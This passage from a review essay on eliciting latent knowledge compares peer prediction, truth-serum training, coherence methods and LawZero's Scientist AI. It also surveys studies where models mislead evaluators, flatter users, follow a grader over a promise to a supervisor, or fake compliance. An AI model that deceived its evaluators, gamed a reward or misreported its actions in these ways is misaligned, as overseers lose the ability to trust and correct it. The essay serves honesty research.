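| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
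| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no variable. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones, while a judge of that size did better than any of the peer scores. So peer prediction seems most useful when no judge close to the participants' ability is available.

The size gap doesn't fully explain the results. In a test on pairs of honest and deceptive copies of a model, the best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, which scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert with 7-billion-parameter participants did so on only 44%. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities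 and −0.56 in general knowledge.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

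However, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once at least half of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the scores usually still favoured honesty, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Peer prediction also worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families, and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. So peer prediction doesn't simply reward resemblance to the majority, but it can fail when most participants are dishonest.

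### Truth serum and elicitation games

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applied the Bayesian truth serum to a single model to reduce sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user. The model answered each true-or-false question 64 times and predicted each time how many people would say "true". The truth serum scored the 64 responses against one another, and training reinforced the high-scoring ones.

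In a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the other four models showed little change on this test. Scoring only the predictions worked almost as well as the full truth serum, and the theory doesn't explain why. When only the answers were scored, the model gave the same answer to everything. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

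They warn that their results "say nothing about correctness", because the reward would preserve a mistaken belief. That isn't a problem if the aim is honesty, but their theory treats whatever a model answers when it isn't deferring to the user as its belief. A human simulator also has such answers, and the truth serum would give it no incentive to replace them.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 7 billion parameters label another model's answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose two labellers agree on "correct" *a* times and on "incorrect" *d* times, and disagree *b* times one way and *c* times the other. The score for the pair is *ad* − *bc* on one half of the questions multiplied by *ad* − *bc* on the other half. A labeller that labels every answer "correct" makes both values zero, so it scores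 zero.

After ten rounds of the game, the labellers' majority vote scored 87.0% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On a broad test of academic subjects, it scored 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. Part of this advantage came from one strong model, which had already scored 82.9% and 62.7% on the two tests alone. On graduate-level questions with four options, the vote scored only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

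The guarantee also relies on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the labellers' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. In their convergence argument, each model also stays close to a truthful starting policy, so the argument doesn't show that the game would make a dishonest model honest.

### Searching for consistent answers

Other methods look for answers that support one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. The assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

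*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and argues that maximizing it keeps the result close to the pretrained model. The pretrained model is a good starting point because it already fits a vast amount of data.

This explanation is less reassuring for hidden facts. Much of the pretraining data is people's writing about what they observed and concluded, so a human account of the vault could be just as coherent as the predictor's, and much more familiar. "The diamond is safe", "nobody tampered with the camera" and "the alarm had no reason to ring" are consistent and easy to predict from one another, even if all three are false.

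### Correlated errors

Running models separately doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

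More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Using models from several developers doesn't clearly help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlations among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. But in the newer experiment, advanced models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider.

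Correlations like these break the assumption of independent errors behind the surrogate scores and the elicitation game.

### When every reporter simulates the same person

None of these experiments used a whole population of human simulators, so we can only infer from the mechanism how peer scores would treat one. Every sufficiently capable reporter can compute what a person would conclude from the footage, so reporters could use that conclusion as a shared signal and agree on it perfectly without communicating.

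In the earlier set of vaults, 60% hold diamonds and another 10% hold convincing fakes. This time, suppose the person never misreads the footage and every reporter can predict the person's conclusion exactly. Each reporter can also tell real diamonds from convincing fakes 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the expert has learned how each reporter answers, a reporter's expected score is the information, in bits, that its answers share with its peers' answers.

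| | Peers report what they believe | Peers simulate the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter says what it believes | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reporter simulates the person | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a lone simulator among honest reporters scores 0.51 instead of 0.63. But simulation is also an equilibrium, and everyone scores higher in it. Honest reporters would score higher than simulators only if they could tell real diamonds from fakes more than 99% of the time.

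This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem that no equilibrium yields a higher score than honesty. In their proof, they compare a participant's personal answer with altered versions of it, but they don't consider a participant that could report a second signal instead. A reporter in the vault has both its own belief and its forecast of the person's conclusion, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is its "personal answer".

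Copies of one model make the problem worse, because a training update changes every copy at once, not just one respondent. Mytsyk and colleagues note a related problem, which is that their truth serum gives the same reward if every response reverses its true answer. They expect a model that starts out mostly truthful to stay that way, because mixing truthful and reversed answers earns less reward than giving only one kind. By the same reasoning, training would push a minority of copies towards what most copies do, whether that is honesty or simulation. A peer score might therefore help to keep an honest population honest, but it couldn't be relied on to make a population of simulators honest.

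### What would make honesty pay

Training the reporters differently could make their errors less alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across different models was better at picking correct solutions than a single model's repeated votes or self-checking, and attributes this to less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of advanced models and those of weaker open-weight ones. Adding five weaker judges to six advanced ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9.

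For hidden facts, diversity would have to ensure that the reporters can't predict each other's answers better by simulating a person than by saying what they believe, not just reduce random error. This seems hard to guarantee, because any model that answers people's questions has to learn how people interpret evidence, however its developers trained it. Weaker models may also miss the hidden theft and so honestly give the same answer as the simulators.

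Giving the peers different information is more promising. Suppose one reporter sees the camera footage, while another sees only laser scans that people can't interpret. The second reporter can't work out what a person would conclude from footage it has never seen. If it is right about whether the diamond is there 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the first reporter scores 0.58 bits by saying what it believes and 0.42 bits by simulating the person. The owner doesn't need to understand the scans, which is an advantage over adding another sensor for people to read.

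The designer would have to guarantee that the scans reveal thefts that fool the camera, that the second reporter has no access to the footage or clues about it, and that the diamond is the main thing the two sources have in common. If both sources also showed whether someone had entered the vault, the reporters could agree on that instead. The search could also find a plan that fools both sensors, as with the scales under the pedestal.

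The third approach is to score reporters against reports known to be honest. Qiu and colleagues use weak models as experts partly because other evidence suggests that such models tend not to deceive, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that judges share. But an honest reference can still be fooled by a fake, and scoring against its report would then reward the simulator. The reference would have to be honest and well informed in the cases where people are fooled, or we would have to know its error rates in those cases.

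Someone could supply such a reference by testing the diamonds in a few randomly chosen vaults, if the test could expose any fake and the reporters couldn't predict which vaults would be opened. But an ordinary proper score on those vaults would then reward honest reports about every vault, so peers would be unnecessary.

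## Does it help to make hidden facts variables of the predictor?

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage, so it needs a separate reporter to answer questions about the diamond. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that wouldn't need one. Its variables are sentences in ordinary language, including sentences about things nobody has observed. The owner could ask it for the probability that the diamond is in the vault, just as they could ask for the probability that the camera will show it. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing this design, which is called Scientist AI.

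### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a guard's log in the training text says "The diamond is in the vault." An ordinary language model would learn to predict such lines. In Scientist AI, a program first rewrites the line as a *communication act*, such as "The guard wrote in the log on 3 March that the diamond is in the vault." The rewritten sentence is true if the guard wrote the line, even if the diamond is gone. The program treats almost everything people write in this way, including greetings, opinions and scientific theories. It reserves plain factual sentences for direct measurements, the outputs of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed.

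The claim "the diamond is in the vault", without the attribution to the guard, is one of these hypotheses, and it becomes a hidden variable that is either true or false. A second model, the Explainer, proposes hidden variables that might account for the log entry, such as whether the guard checked the pedestal or copied the previous day's entry. Its proposals must include the claim itself. The predictor assigns probabilities to these variables and uses them to predict the entry, so training adjusts its beliefs about the diamond as well as about what guards write.

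The target of this training is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior *P*₀ over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and the prior favours programs with short descriptions. If *D*ₙ is the set of *n* rewritten records, the target is

*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ).

Unlike a score on footage, the prior and the data together fix a probability for every hidden fact, even if nobody ever checks it.

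Training also never depends on whether anyone approves of an answer or on what happens after someone acts on it, so the predictor has no direct incentive to forecast an evaluator's verdict. Once the system is in use, separate code can withhold an answer if, according to the predictor, releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm.

### Five statements about one diamond

Separating claims from facts lets the predictor give them different probabilities. In this made-up example, four dealers selling shares in the diamond say it is in the vault, and an inspector says it isn't.

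| Source | Chance of saying "it's there" if it is | Chance of saying "it's there" if it's gone | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four dealers | 0.98 | 0.90 | "It's there" |
| Inspector | 0.95 | 0.05 | "It's gone" |

Suppose the diamond was as likely to be there as not before anyone spoke, and the sources make their mistakes independently. The odds that it is there are then

(0.98 / 0.90)⁴ × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1.406 × 0.0526 = 0.074,

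which is a probability of 0.07. The chance that a fifth dealer will say it is there is

0.07 × 0.98 + 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.91.

A good imitator of dealers should therefore give "it's there" a probability of 0.91. Scientist AI assigns that probability to the variable "the fifth dealer says the diamond is in the vault" and 0.07 to a separate variable, "the diamond is in the vault". This separation would help with the superstitions and popular errors that a next-token predictor learns to reproduce.

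The predictor has to learn the reliabilities in the table from data. Each communication act is labeled with its source, venue and date, so the predictor can learn how often inspectors were right in cases that a measurement later settled. For claims that no measurement has settled, how often sources agree gives some evidence of their reliability. As with the surrogate scores, though, agreement is a good guide only if the sources don't make the same mistakes.

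### What the argument guarantees

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates *P*ₙ and doesn't shape its answers to bring about some outcome. This differs somewhat from the usual sense of honesty, saying what one believes, because it compares the answers with an ideal calculation rather than with the network's internal state. They also accept that *P*ₙ can be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad.

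The paper's strongest accuracy result, Proposition 4.16, covers only *observable* statements whose truth the recorded data settle. A statement is observable if someone could observe it directly or deduce it from direct observations. The predictor labels a statement "true" if its probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computation, these labels approach those of the ideal posterior. The result applies to the output of a program, but not to whether a diamond has left the vault when the data leave that open. The paper notes that most statements fall outside the result.

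For everything else, including people's thoughts and intentions, which the paper classes as unobservable, there is Claim 4.18. It concerns statements such as "*P*ₙ puts the probability of the diamond being there between 0.05 and 0.09". Such a statement is a piece of mathematics, true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, even if the diamond's location isn't settled. If the predictor's error is at most *δ*, then

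*l* + *δ* < *Q* < *h* − *δ* implies *l* < *P*ₙ < *h*,

where *Q* is the predictor's answer and *l* and *h* are the ends of the interval. An answer of 0.07 with an error below 0.02 would place *P*ₙ between 0.05 and 0.09. But if the dealers had bribed the inspector, and the prior made bribery very improbable, the answer could be an excellent estimate of *P*ₙ and still badly mislead the owner.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on an earlier version of the design, Bengio argued that people could trust the system when it expressed high confidence, and that it might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The 2026 paper supports a narrower claim, that the predictor rarely becomes confident where the ideal posterior is not. If the posterior is confident and wrong, an accurate predictor will be too.

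Two assumptions connect these results to the meaning of the answers. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models with the most posterior weight typically include hidden facts about the world that are central to explaining what people say. Assumption 4.11 is that the trained predictor has "semantic coverage", meaning that it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data do. If the predictor gave equal weight to two readings, one with an answer of 0.02 and the other with an answer of 0.98, it would answer 0.50, and the owner would at least know that something was unclear. The paper argues informally for both assumptions but describes them as empirical premises that any real implementation should test.

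### Two explanations of the same statements

In the earlier collection of vaults, 60% hold diamonds, 10% hold fakes that look perfect on camera, and 30% look empty. The records contain only statements by viewers, each of whom reads the footage correctly 80% of the time. One causal model includes the fakes, while another leaves them out and assumes that 70% of the vaults hold diamonds and that viewers are right about the diamond 80% of the time. Both models give every possible set of statements exactly the same probability, so the records never change the prior odds between them.

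The prior favours short descriptions, and the model without fakes is shorter. If describing the fakes takes ten extra bits, the model with fakes gets 1/1024 as much prior weight as the other. Suppose that ten viewers all say that a vault holds a diamond. The model with fakes gives the diamond a probability of 0.857, since 60 of every 70 vaults that look full hold a real diamond. The model without fakes gives it almost exactly 1, and the weighted average is 0.9999. The predictor would classify "the diamond is in the vault" as true, although one in seven such vaults holds a fake. It would match *P*ₙ perfectly, but its variable for the diamond would in effect stand for "the vault looks full".

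Verified facts can break the tie between the two models. If someone tests the stones in 14 vaults that look full and finds two fakes, that is about the number the model with fakes predicts. Under the other model, both results must be test errors. If such errors happen once in a thousand tests, the results favour the model with fakes by about 3,200 to 1. That outweighs the ten bits, and the probability of a diamond in the next vault that looks full falls to 0.89. Each further set of seven tests that finds one fake multiplies the odds by another 57.

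The best argument for Scientist AI is that a hidden fact usually has many consequences besides the one on camera. After a diamond theft, the thief may sell the stone, an insurer may pay a claim, and a dealer may notice that a rare diamond has come onto the market. A predictor trained on a wide range of records could use all of these consequences as evidence, whereas the SmartVault's reporter had only footage and human labels.

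However, the tie would return if a fake also passed the test, or if the theft's other traces never reached the records. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become fully informative as they grow, but this means only that the data eventually reveal everything about the causal model that the observable variables could reveal. In the paper's example, no amount of data can show whether a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds or the other way round. That ambiguity is harmless, but the same limit could leave open whether the vault is full or only looks full, which matters a great deal.

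### Does the name stay on the right variable?

A causal model might include variables for both the diamond and what well-informed people would conclude about it. Training could then link the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" to the people's conclusion instead of the diamond itself, much as it could produce a human simulator instead of a direct reporter.

Logic has a general version of this worry. An *interpretation* assigns objects and relations to words, and the same sentence can be true under one interpretation and false under another. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So if a learner can match words to parts of a predictor in any way, it may be able to make all the training answers true without matching "diamond" to diamonds. Everything that follows logically from those answers would also be true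 under that match, so checking the learner's deductions wouldn't expose the error.

More data removes the accidental matches. Suppose a predictor has a million unrelated yes-or-no features, each as likely to be on as off, and people have labelled ten vaults. About 980 features will agree with all ten labels by chance. With 100 labels, there will almost certainly be none. But the feature "a well-informed person would conclude that the diamond is there" will still agree with all the labels, as long as nobody was fooled about the labelled vaults.

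A model's structure doesn't determine what it represents, either. Without labels, a diagram of planets orbiting the sun could be mistaken for an old-fashioned picture of an atom. In Scientist AI, the labels are sentences, and Bengio and colleagues argue that three things keep them attached to the right variables.

One reason to expect the variables to represent the facts they are named after is that facts are shared causes. If a compound is toxic, that single fact helps to explain laboratory reports, warnings and news stories in several languages. A variable with a scrambled meaning, such as a "diamond" variable that stands for eggs, would have to explain all of them too, which should take a longer description. This is a good argument against scrambled meanings, but a weaker one against variables that represent informed opinion, which is also a single cause of many statements and is closer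 to them in the causal chain. A separate variable for the fact is useful because it explains things that opinion doesn't, such as the weight shown on a scale.

The second reply appeals to verified facts, which the records state in the same plain form as the hidden hypotheses. If "the stone in vault 12 is glass" appears as a measurement, and well-informed people had believed otherwise, a predictor that read plain sentences as informed opinion would get a worse score. This seems to be the strongest of the three replies, but its force depends on how many such cases the data contain, because plain sentences can be read as either fact or informed opinion wherever the two agree.

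The third is that language is compositional, meaning that the sense of a sentence depends on its parts. A predictor that has learned what "diamond" and "in the vault" mean in thousands of other sentences can't easily give them a special meaning in one. But it could read every plain sentence as "a well-informed person would conclude that ...".

Such a reading would pass most of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose. One test checks whether paraphrases and translations get the same answer, as they would from a well-informed person. Another checks entailments and contradictions, but someone who concludes that the diamond is in the vault will also conclude that the vault isn't empty. A third compares answers about a fact with answers about who asserts it. In the dealers' case, a well-informed person who had read all five statements would put the probability at 0.07, the same as the posterior.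 That comparison could detect a predictor whose answers match what people commonly say instead of the truth, but not one whose answers match what the best-informed people would say.

A more demanding test would use questions on which experts agreed and were wrong, even though the evidence already on record was against them. Researchers could train the predictor only on records from before anyone noticed the mistake and check whether it gave the experts' view a low probability. Success would show that the variable can differ from informed opinion. It would be weaker evidence about facts that nobody ever discovers, because the test can't include them.

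### Knowledge that never becomes a sentence

Bengio and his co-authors say their design only partly mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer puts its hidden variables into words, and the predictor's probabilities for them feed into its final answer, so people can inspect that part of the reasoning. But the predictor is still a neural network, and its hidden layers may contain conclusions that never appear as sentences. The paper's accuracy condition allows this, because a network could detect the theft in those layers and still give the answer that matches *P*ₙ.

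They reply that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't rely on independence, and the figure is only meant to give a sense of scale. But the SmartVault's owner can lose the diamond through a single wrong answer, and on the same assumption one predictor in 100 would give it. The paper explicitly leaves isolated honest mistakes out of scope.

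### What exists so far

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training an honest system only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. Both changes are still largely unspecified. The paper defines the objective by the answer that minimises it, *P*ₙ, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic set of variables. It lists requirements for the data-rewriting step but gives no finished algorithm.

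Rewriting may well be hard to automate. A language model could turn "the diamond may be in the vault" into "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault", and the predictor would then treat a cautious guard as a careless one. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about how language models distort certainty in this way when they rewrite text. Mistaking a claim for a measurement would do more damage, because the predictor treats measurements as true. The paper tells the rewriting program to classify a sentence as a claim unless it records a direct measurement, a computation or a proof, and recommends checks for suspicious records.

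The paper reports no experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the system. Bengio and his co-authors don't want to start from an existing language model, but they think fine-tuning one on rewritten data could provide early evidence about the method. Such a model would already have learned to predict what people write, so it would be useful for testing whether fine-tuning makes "X is true" mean anything more than "people would say X".

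## Do trained models say what they know or what evaluators will accept?

A human simulator gives answers that people would accept, even when it has worked out that they are false. To show that a trained model does this, researchers need evidence that evaluators accept its false answers and that the model had worked out the true ones. Many experiments show only that evaluators accept the false answers, so the model may have given them by mistake.

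In 2021, larger language models repeated common misconceptions more often than smaller ones on the TruthfulQA test, although *The MASK Benchmark* notes that even larger models later reversed this trend. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts later research on sycophancy, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, and that training on these preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement. Neither finding by itself showed that the models knew the correct answers when they gave false ones.

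### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on a reward that imitated human judgement. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The researchers could check these verdicts because people working without a time limit had already determined the right answers and written thorough tests for the programs.

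Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
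|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar passages | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points under the Chatbot Arena reward. The evaluators' error rate when choosing between two answers was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

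The programming model seems to have learned what evaluators check. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though it had not been trained on those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could tell it was wrong. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and people mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

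The evaluators' pay for checking programs did not follow a proper scoring rule. A verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, while one with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. An evaluator who thought her verdict was 60% likely to be right could therefore expect $5.80 by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against treating the stated confidences as probabilities. The error rates in the table depend only on whether an evaluator's confidence was above 50%.

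The study is strong evidence that training on human judgement can make wrong answers more convincing. It doesn't show that the models knew the right answers, because nobody measured what they believed, and a model can learn to write a persuasive solution to a problem it can't solve.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model extremely sycophantic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful. Here too, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model had judged the claim false.

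### When the prompt contains the truth

One way to establish what a model knows is to put the information in its prompt. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a shopping assistant a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. For the cheapest product, they varied whether the table listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

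When the table listed the feature as absent, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the entry was blank, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probabilities it gave the options as its beliefs. They measured indifference to truth as 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so a score of 0 means the two are perfectly correlated. The score rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

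Where the table listed the feature as missing, this is good evidence that the model had the true answer and gave a different one. In the blank cases, it had no answer to hide and made one up. But the model only had to read the table, whereas the SmartVault's predictor has to work out that the diamond is gone. The models were also small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

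Counting false statements would have missed some of the harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each misleading technique reduced the value of customers' purchases. After training, the most harmful technique was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Its estimated harm rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it on their scale.

Training on preferences doesn't make every kind of dishonesty more common. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that only appear to help. Among the six publicly available models it compared, those trained only to imitate examples faked compliance slightly more often than those also trained on preferences, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect,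 and the comparison didn't test whether each model could have given a real answer.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that does what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained each of two copies of the model on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour showed how much they followed the grader.

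The researchers could have described the grader in the prompt instead, but capable models may recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and sided with the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also grew on average during training, although the trend varied by task.

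The late version often stated its choice in its written reasoning, so it wasn't breaking the promise by mistake. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an evaluation simulator in a large model, because changing only the model's beliefs about what its evaluators wanted greatly changed its behaviour. But the experiment concerned promises and coding style, not answers about facts that nobody could check. The versions also predate any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

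### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make use of a model's sensitivity to its evaluators by describing the evaluator in each prompt. It reports two small experiments on how a model trained this way behaves when the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters checked users' one-digit additions. When a user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for approving it, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt expressed it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was 0%. The researchers compared this with training without labels and training with random labels, and ran each version nine times.

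| | No labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums approved | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The first row is apparently a share of all answers, and half of the users' sums were wrong, so without correct labels the model approved almost every wrong sum. The averages for correct labels combine six runs in which the model learned to follow the label with three in which it remained as sycophantic as before training.

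The same model approved more wrong sums when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. A model of this size can surely add one-digit numbers, so this is good evidence that it could tell that a sum was wrong and still approve it. However, the researchers didn't measure its beliefs separately.

The test was easier than the SmartVault problem in one important way. Correcting a wrong sum earned more than approving it whenever *s* was below 1, which corresponds to labels below 67%, so the model only had to extend behaviour it had learned at 33–67% down to 0%. In the SmartVault, it would have no examples of an evaluator who rewards reporting undetectable tampering. The comparison also favoured the labels, because the average value of *s* was 1. A model without information about the evaluator's suggestibility therefore earned as much on average by approving a wrong sum as by correcting it,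 and had no incentive to change its original behaviour.

The other experiment trained a Llama model on political texts with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each text with its slant. The researchers then asked for "unbiased" answers to new pairs of questions. The model treated both sides evenly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with random labels. Before this training, the figure was 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted texts. The original model also refused to answer more often.

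The result is encouraging because the training data contained no unbiased examples. It doesn't show whether a model hides the truth, because political balance isn't a fact that the model could have known and withheld. One Claude model graded the answers and another wrote the training texts, so the grader may have scored a familiar style more highly.

### Scoring stated confidence

Some recent training methods apply a proper scoring rule to what a model says about its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and rewarded it with

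*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer has probability *p* of matching, the best confidence is *q* = *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to match and stating its true confidence.

The logarithmic score doesn't combine with a reward for correctness in this way. An answer with a 0.6 chance of matching and an honestly reported confidence of 0.6 would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. An answer the model knows is wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. So the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues point out that the Brier score avoids this problem because it is bounded.

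In one study, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. When only correct answers were rewarded, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced this gap to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

The improvement in calibration also carried over to six datasets that the model hadn't trained on. The gap there was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the Brier score. Accuracy was slightly higher too, at 56.2% instead of 53.9%.

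In the passage task, a program compared each answer with the reference text character by character. For mathematics, another program checked whether the answer was equivalent to the reference answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), the score depends on whether the answer the model has already given is correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, but still applies the Brier score to whether the final answer matches a reference.

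The overconfident models may not have estimated their chance of being wrong until training taught them to, so these results don't show that they had been withholding such an estimate. They learned to report the chance that their answer matched the reference answer, which is the chance of being right only if the reference is reliable.

### Rewarding an admission separately

A model rewarded for appearing to succeed at a task could lose that reward by admitting that it cheated. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after each main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from success at the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that these confessions rarely left out misbehaviour.

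A correct confession shows that the model could recognise what it had done, but not that it would otherwise have denied doing it. A failure to confess could be a lie or a mistake. Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes a reason to deny cheating, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge can't recognise a false answer, the reward for the confession has the same weakness as the reward for the answer.

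*Split Personality Training* uses an "honest persona" stored in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers. Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, whereas training for confessions changes the weights that also produce the ordinary answers. What the persona learns still depends on its training examples and rewards, so it may not report everything the main model knows.

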